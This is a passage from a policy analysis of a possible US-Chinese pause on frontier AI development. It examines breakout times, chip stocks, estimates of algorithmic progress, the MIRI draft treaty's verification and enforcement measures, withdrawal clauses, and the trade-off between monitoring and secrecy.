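Month 18.9 comes from a worked example, and Gan warns against reading it as a forecast of how long a treaty would last. The finding that a later breakout takes less time if chips accumulate and the gap stays fixed is much better supported, and none of Gan's variations reverses it.

The starting catch-up time of 12 months is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy scenarios. Its *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. The 2025 treaty's drafters estimated six months, which is shorter than the critical window, so with that figure and Gan's other numbers the agreement would fail on its first day.

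The values of the outcomes are even less well supported. Gan builds them from the worth of surviving, the extra worth of controlling the technology, the costs of development, and the risk of catastrophe, and says that no evidence guides the first two. If a successful breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, inspectors would need a 50 per cent chance of catching it. The most monitoring that the countries would pay for gives inspectors a 49 per cent chance on the first day, so this change alone would rule out the agreement.

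The main example also assumes less danger than the scenario that supplied its other numbers. In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries show restraint and 40 per cent if they race, whereas in the scenario a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower go ahead than restart, and the follower knows it, so the threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research. The agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4. If development is much less dangerous than in the scenario, restraint is worth less and the agreement lasts a few days.

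A more basic assumption is that being overtaken is decisive. In Gan's model, a follower that breaks out on the first day passes the frozen leader after a year. Even if the leader waits out the full 36 months, it still reaches AI that surpasses top human experts in every field before the follower does, at month 39.6. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front, and its own research runs at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace. As Gan acknowledges, the danger in the main example therefore comes entirely from what the follower might do with a temporary lead, such as attacking the leader's networks or threatening the leader. The assumption is the sceptics' claim that moving first brings an advantage, and a reader who doubts that claim has little reason to accept the date.

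However, the 13 per cent figure applies to a follower with weak research of its own. A leader facing a near equal could not count on recovering, and waiting would be riskier.

The model also covers a single round of decisions. A government that breaks out cannot change its mind, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and neither side has a reputation to protect in later rounds. Cooperation could be easier with repeated dealings and harder with false alarms. The only drawback of monitoring in the model is the resources it uses, though a government might care more about the secrets that a rival's inspectors would see.

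### If the chips stop accumulating

Gan's clock depends on the stock of chips growing fourfold every year throughout the pause. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and if this continued until 2030, such runs could use roughly 3,000 times more. But this growth does not directly measure growth in the stock, because a developer can enlarge a run by using more of the chips it already has.

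A pause would also remove one reason to buy chips. Companies would still want them to serve customers, but that demand might or might not keep the factories busy. Gan assumes the growth but concedes that a pause could change investment. The AI Futures Project worries about the same accumulation for a different reason. It describes the computing power left unused by an international pause as "dry tinder" that could allow extremely fast development once the agreement dissolved.

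A cap on the number of chips would keep chip growth from shortening the catch-up time any further. If the stock stopped growing on the first day of the pause, Gan's equations give a constant catch-up time of about 15 months. This is longer than the original 12 months because that figure includes chips the follower adds while catching up. If the cap came a year into the pause, the catch-up time would settle at a little over ten months. Either cap would keep it well above the critical 6.89 months, as long as nothing else made research or training easier.

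### Better algorithms

A cap on chips would not stop algorithmic progress, meaning reductions in the compute needed to train a model of a given quality. Much of this progress may come from better training data.

Estimates of the rate disagree widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three of between about threefold and fourfold a year, although one measures the falling cost of running models, not of training them. The best-known estimate, by Ho and others in 2024, is threefold a year, and it covers only the pretraining of models from 2012 to 2023.

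*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 tests. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the paper's main estimate of algorithmic progress as sixfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) sorts models released between 2023 and 2025 by ability and measures how fast the least compute used to train a model at each level fell. The median rate across the levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

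The table applies these numbers to the earlier 165-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 500 times the 2025 draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. The calculation holds each rate constant.

| Gain in efficiency per year | Gain after two years | Operations then needed | Time on 100,000 chips | Years until the run is legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9× | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 18 days | 5.7 |
| 6× | 36× | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 days | 3.5 |
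| 16× | 256× | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 15 hours | 2.2 |
| 60× | 3,600× | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1 hour | 1.5 |

Even the lowest rate would undermine a fixed limit. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that originally needed 9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120B. The limit would have to fall to about a ninth of its original value to stay equally strict.

If efficiency improved 16-fold a year, inspectors would have trouble even detecting the relevant runs. After two years, a run just under the draft treaty's monitoring threshold of 10²² operations could match one that originally needed 2.6 × 10²⁴, well above the banned level. The 16 chips that the treaty lets anyone keep outside monitored sites could complete the smaller run in about three weeks.

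### How fast would algorithms improve during a pause?

The 60-fold figure is hard to rely on. MIRI's method gives a separate rate for each level of ability, and these range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Some are based on two models. A sceptical commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that later models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on the tests. The author's own best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. When both predicted how much compute a given level of ability would need a year later, the sceptic's forecast implied a 13-fold gain. They agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress.

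Epoch AI's reviewer estimates a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to 50-fold, and says the guess might change from day to day. Compounded over two years, that range becomes fourfold to 2,500-fold. If negotiators used numbers this uncertain to set a schedule for lowering the limit, the schedule would be far too strict or far too loose.

All these estimates come from years when companies were competing hard and had more compute every year, and a pause would change both conditions. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that many efficiency gains depend on scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about six times as efficient as its predecessor in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. In very small runs, a decade of progress might improve efficiency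 only 20-fold, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold at the frontier.

If that holds more generally, a cap on the size of runs would also slow algorithmic progress, because developers would get less from each new method and could not test which ones work at full scale. The case of 16 chips running for three weeks would then be the least likely of those above. But the largest experiment used only 10¹⁸ operations, a millionth of the draft treaty's limit, so the conclusions about larger runs are extrapolations.

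Better data could sustain the gains. Developers can use a strong model to write training material for a smaller one, a technique related to *distillation*, in which the smaller model learns to imitate the larger. Epoch AI gives an early example in which the smaller model kept 97 per cent of the original's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. Estimates of catch-up progress include such gains, because they count only the compute that went into the smaller model. During a pause, a follower trying to reach the leader's level could still use the strongest permitted models this way, along with any forbidden model that someone had kept. A leader trying to go beyond the frontier would have no stronger model to learn from, so the highest estimates probably overstate what it could gain.

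Gan's model can give a rough idea of how this affects an agreement that caps chips. Suppose the stock of chips is frozen but efficiency triples each year, and tripling efficiency speeds up the follower's research as much as tripling its chips would. The catch-up time falls from about 12½ months to seven after two years, so the agreement can hold until about month 25 instead of 18.9. With a sixfold gain each year, the agreement lasts about 14 months. With a 16-fold gain it lasts about seven, which is worse than with no cap on chips and no improvement in algorithms.

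Those dates assume steady progress, but past progress has been uneven. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gains, and most of the rest came from one change in the balance between model size and training data. Between such steps there were long periods of small refinements. During a pause, the catch-up time might therefore change little for years, then shrink by months because of a single discovery that one side had no obligation to report.

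## What could lengthen the margin or make a breakout pay less?

Negotiators who expect the margin to shrink during a pause can try to slow a breakout, detect it sooner or respond faster. They can also try to reduce what a state would gain from breaking out.

The fullest plan is the 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its drafters, who work at MIRI, want a halt that could last decades because they doubt anyone could control a superintelligence built with today's methods. They admit the political will for it does not yet exist.

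### Slowing a breakout

The draft would monitor training runs above 10²² operations and ban those above 10²⁴. Before a run between those thresholds, the developer would submit its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. Developers could use at most 10²³ operations to retrain older models. By the drafters' count, 50 to 100 models in mid-2025 had already used more compute than the ban would allow, and many of them had public weights. Nobody can stop people from using those models, but a cap on retraining would keep them from getting much better.

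Rules like these do not slow a state that has decided to ignore them, so the draft also covers chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to declared sites, and then update a register of them every 90 days. Owners could still use their chips remotely, as cloud customers do now. A US-Chinese council could cap yearly chip production so that countries could replace worn-out chips but not add to their stock. That would stop the accumulation behind Gan's shrinking catch-up times. Monitoring production looks feasible for now, because Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, which it would have to open to inspectors.

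The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips. The drafters fear that without these limits even home computers would eventually become dangerous. They propose interviews, auditors inside high-risk organisations and checks on where former AI researchers work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI without attracting attention. The research restrictions are probably the hardest of the draft's measures to verify and the most harmful to science.

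A more drastic treaty would destroy existing chips and close the factories that make them. The drafters think a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because existing AI is useful and because they are optimistic that monitoring and enforcement would stop a violator in time. Iran's case gives reason to doubt this, because detecting its breaches did not bring it back within the limits.

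All these limits start from something that inspectors can count. A proposal published in September 2026 starts from the breakout time instead, as the Iran negotiators did. It would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from there to dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or that could help someone cause a pandemic. The target leaves a large allowance for error, aiming for a true breakout time of at least a year, because governments react slowly and nobody can predict AI progress closely. If the estimate turned out to be three times too long, a three-year target would still leave a year to act, while a one-year target would leave only four months, which is probably too little.

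Under the proposal, governments could permit a stronger model if they allowed fewer chips, since both affect how fast a violator could break out. They could also tighten the limits later. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the overseers might order the deletion of the strongest permitted model. If someone published a model above the limit, they might cut the number of chips any one organisation could hold.

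The target would be hard to reach even if the proposal's estimates, which are one person's guesses, are right. They put self-improving AI one to two years away at the current pace, and the best open models six to eight months behind the leading private ones. Deleting every private frontier model would therefore leave the world 18 to 32 months from self-improving AI. At the lower end of that range, governments would also have to cut the number of chips to reach the target.

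Someone must also have the authority to tighten a limit. In the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. The country with the most to lose could therefore let the change lapse by withholding approval.

### Noticing it sooner

Detection would start with each country declaring its chips. Inspectors would then compare the declarations with sales records, electricity use and satellite images. Some verification methods are ready, while others still need years of engineering. Most entries below come from Scher and Thiergart, but the times for secure location checks come from an estimate that the MIRI drafters cite.

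| Method | How it works | How soon | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Almost immediately | Foreigners need access to data centres |
| Slower links | Groups of chips get connections fast enough to answer users but too slow to train together | Soon, with small changes to existing equipment | Inspectors must keep checking the equipment |
| Location checks | Chips report where they are | Months for a weak version, two to five years for a secure one | An owner who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location |
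| Secure add-on processors | A tamper-resistant processor records or restricts what a chip does | Under two years to design and test, then time to fit | A well-resourced state may break in |
| Repeating work | Inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results | Years | Both sides have to trust the same data centre |

Some of these times date from 2024, and a year later the MIRI drafters knew of no significant progress on secure chips.

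To check a chip's location, several servers around the world send it a question and time its reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within four thousandths must be within 400 kilometres of the server. Whoever holds the chip can delay the reply to make it seem further away, but can make it seem nearer only with the secret key, which would let a computer near the server answer in the chip's place.

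A data centre could show that it had too little unexplained chip time for a banned run, so inspectors would not have to identify every task on every chip. On the earlier assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 800,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, and if inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the remaining 360,000 are too few. But unexplained time adds up, and after a little over two months it would be enough for the run. At a site with 100,000 chips, the run would take only about 1 per cent of a month's capacity, so inspectors would have to account for about 99 per cent.

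The MIRI drafters think intelligence agencies could probably find a hidden site with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. A site with 1,000 chips could cross the draft's limit in about a month, but it would need 45 years for the run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The first inventory might also miss many chips. The drafters estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A state that gathered a million of them in one place could finish the 5 × 10²⁶ run in 17 days.

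If one country suspected a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to grant access within 24 hours, compared with up to 24 days under the Iran deal. But the request needs the consensus of the council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries run their own verification efforts and giving them everything the technical body learns. States inspecting each other is the most common arrangement in existing treaties, according to Uppsala University (2026), which proposes a three-layer mixture of inspectors for AI.

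*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But it says that verifying detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would probably face severe political obstacles.

### Deciding and acting faster

Governments lose time arguing about what a violation means and how to respond. Daley wants them to agree on the consequences in advance. These would increase in steps, perhaps from extra inspections for a first offence to loss of access to the other country's market for a more serious one.

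Under the MIRI draft, an accused government would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, other members could impose sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips of a state that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state had signed. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The drafters spell this out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen.

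That promise suffers from the commitment problem. A state that has just broken its promise not to train a forbidden model has little reason to keep its promise not to hit back. A threat to bomb a data centre in a small country might be credible, but bombing one in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. Governments may also hesitate over measures well short of force. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington usually avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. A list of consequences can shorten the debate, but someone still has to decide to apply it.

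AI chips could carry locks that stop them from working without a fresh licence signed by several governments. Other governments would then not have to agree on a response to a breakout, because any one of them could refuse to sign, and the violator's chips would shut down when the current licence ran out. With 30-day licences, a violator with 100,000 chips could complete at most 18 per cent of the 165-day run. A violator with a million chips could finish the run in 17 days, so its licences would have to be shorter, perhaps a week.

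The MIRI drafters mention licences and two other ideas without adopting them. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or countries could put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. None of this is ready. The two-to-five-year estimate for secure location checks also applies to chip locks, and existing chips would need new parts, which the drafters hope could be fitted in one or two years.

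The larger drawback is political, because each government would be giving a rival the power to turn off computers that its banks, hospitals and perhaps its army use. The rival might do so during a dispute over trade or Taiwan. A flaw in the locks could also let a third party shut down everyone's chips. Governments could limit these risks by putting the locks only on chips at large training sites, but a violator might then move its training elsewhere.

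### Leaving with notice

Treaties usually let members leave if they give notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days and the Outer Space Treaty a year. The MIRI draft also requires a year's notice, during which the departing country would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its equipment for making more. The drafters found no clear precedent for that condition. After leaving, the country would still face sabotage or attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

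Finke recommends only four months' notice for withdrawal, so that members are free to train again by the time an outsider could finish building a data centre. This reason has little to do with warning the other members, and Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

The members who stay need enough time to respond before the departing country reaches a forbidden model. Notice saves them the time needed to detect a breakout, but in the earlier hypothetical case they would still need seven months to decide and act. The table assumes that the departing country keeps its chips and starts training a model or using a stored one on the day its notice ends.

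| What the departing country has | Margin with 4 months' notice | Margin with 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips and no stored model | +2.4 months | +10.4 months |
| 1,000,000 chips and no stored model | −2.4 months | +5.6 months |
| A stored model above the limit | −3 months | +5 months |

Four months is therefore too short if the departing country has either a very large stock of chips or a forbidden model. Even the first case leaves little room for delay. An agreement could set the period at four months when the members confirm that an outsider is building, and at twelve otherwise. But members may disagree about what an outsider is doing, and a government that wanted to leave would have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

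A notice period also doesn't restrain a government that ignores it. North Korea began removing seals ten days after announcing that it would end its freeze. The MIRI clause gives a government a reason to ignore the notice period, because a country that leaves lawfully gives a year's warning and loses its chips, while one that breaks the limit keeps them until somebody takes them away. The clause can work only if the other countries respond to an unannounced breakout at least as harshly as to a lawful withdrawal.

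An end date creates a similar problem. Finke suggests that the agreement should run for five years, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organisation works out when development would be safe. Finke warns that if companies expect the limits to end, they could use the last months to prepare, so the restrictions might have to become stricter as the date approached.

### Making a lead worth less

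A lead is worth less if rivals can catch up quickly. Governments might let each side keep enough chips, staff and saved work to resume as soon as another side breaks out. In Gan's main example, the agreement lasts eight months longer if the leader can restart at once than if restarting takes two months. This would require no new technology, but companies would have to keep paying engineers to stay prepared for work they were not allowed to do.

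Whatever lets a country respond quickly to a breakout also lets it break out quickly. Suppose that restarting from a cold halt takes three months of preparation, followed by the 165-day run on 100,000 chips. Governments that wanted to stop a violator with sanctions or force would have about eight and a half months to act, compared with five and a half if every country stayed ready to restart. But a cold halt would hurt a rival that wanted to catch up instead, because the violator could prepare in secret while the rival started from nothing.

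Negotiators therefore have to decide how they would respond to a violation. They should make restarting slow for everyone if they expect to stop the violator, and fast if they expect to match it.

These aims conflict less under a cap on chips than they first appear to. If two countries have 100,000 chips each and one restarts 30 days after the other, it finishes 30 days later. If they have 10,000 each, the run takes four and a half years, and the second country still finishes 30 days later. Smaller stocks therefore give governments more time to stop the violator without making the violator harder to match. This works only if the countries have similar stocks and AI does not speed up its own development. Otherwise, a 30-day lead could grow.

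Other safeguards would make it harder for a rival to match a violator. Concentrating chips in a few declared sites makes them easier to watch and disable, which the MIRI drafters count as an advantage. It also makes it easier for a violator to destroy its rival's chips before the rival can catch up, as with missiles that could not survive a first strike. Chip licences could also prevent a rival from catching up, because a country that found a way around the locks on its own chips could still refuse to let its rival's chips restart. A third body would need the power to approve licences in such a case, and both countries would have to trust it.

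Matching is no remedy if nobody can control superintelligence. The MIRI drafters believe nobody can, so they think the reward for going first doesn't exist. A government that agreed would have no reason to break out, because it would expect to die along with its rivals. In the earlier calculation, a successful breakout would then be worth less than complying, and no monitoring would be necessary. But the drafters judged in mid-2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to accept a halt. A treaty also has to deal with governments that change their minds, and even leaders who believe in the danger might think their own scientists could manage it.

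Governments could also reduce the reward for a breakout by strengthening their defences, for example by fixing the software flaws that a forbidden model would exploit. The drafters doubt that this would be enough, since biological weapons may be much easier to make than to defend against, and attackers could strike before defenders fixed the flaws. Stronger defences would still help, and they do not require a treaty.

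### What monitoring gives away

Almost every measure that speeds up detection requires governments to show a rival something they would prefer to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this the main reason states seldom limit their weapons. Building weapons, like war, wastes resources that an agreement could save. But to trust an agreement, each state has to see enough of the other's activity to be sure it is complying, and a state that sees much more than that may learn how to win a war. They conclude that an agreement is possible only when monitoring can provide enough assurance without exposing too much.

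How much monitoring exposes depends partly on the technology. Daley draws on a comparison in Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* between missiles in silos and biological weapons. Satellites can count silos, which are used only for missiles. A fermentation tank can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, so inspectors have to go inside the factory, which exposes its trade secrets. Daley places AI between the two. Data centres are large and easy to recognise, but one building may serve customers, scientists, spies and the armed forces at once. An inspector who checks how its chips are being used could also learn how fast the country could mobilise them for war and where its weak points are. The register of sites in the MIRI draft would give each side a list of targets.

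The draft would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. It acknowledges that other members might consider this unfair. A violator would also know to hide a training run at one of these sites.

Better technology may not solve the problem, because the AI tools that help inspectors spot a forbidden run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. A government has to worry about what its rival's future tools will find in data it hands over today. Daley expects the government to restrict access in response, which leaves the rival less certain and more likely to demand further inspections. He proposes designing monitoring to reveal only whether a country is complying, and letting the inspected country check what information left the site. Researchers have measured such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that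 a whole inspection system could withstand a determined state.

The obstacle does not always prevent agreement, since states have signed arms-control agreements with intrusive inspections before. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues, according to New Books Network's summary, that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make rivals more willing to sign. This suggests negotiators should have a design ready before such an opportunity arises.

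A longer breakout time would also make monitoring less intrusive. If governments need seven months to decide and act, inspectors have to find a breakout at least seven months before it succeeds. With 100,000 chips, the run takes 165 days, which is less than seven months, so no inspection schedule would work. With 50,000 chips, the run takes about 11 months, and a visit every three or four months would be enough. With 10,000, it takes four and a half years, and inspectors could come every three years. Fewer visits would expose fewer secrets and cost less, which matters because there is a limit to what countries will pay for monitoring, as Gan's model shows. But if algorithms became three times as efficient, the 10,000-chip run would take only 18 months, and inspectors would have to visit at least every 11 months.
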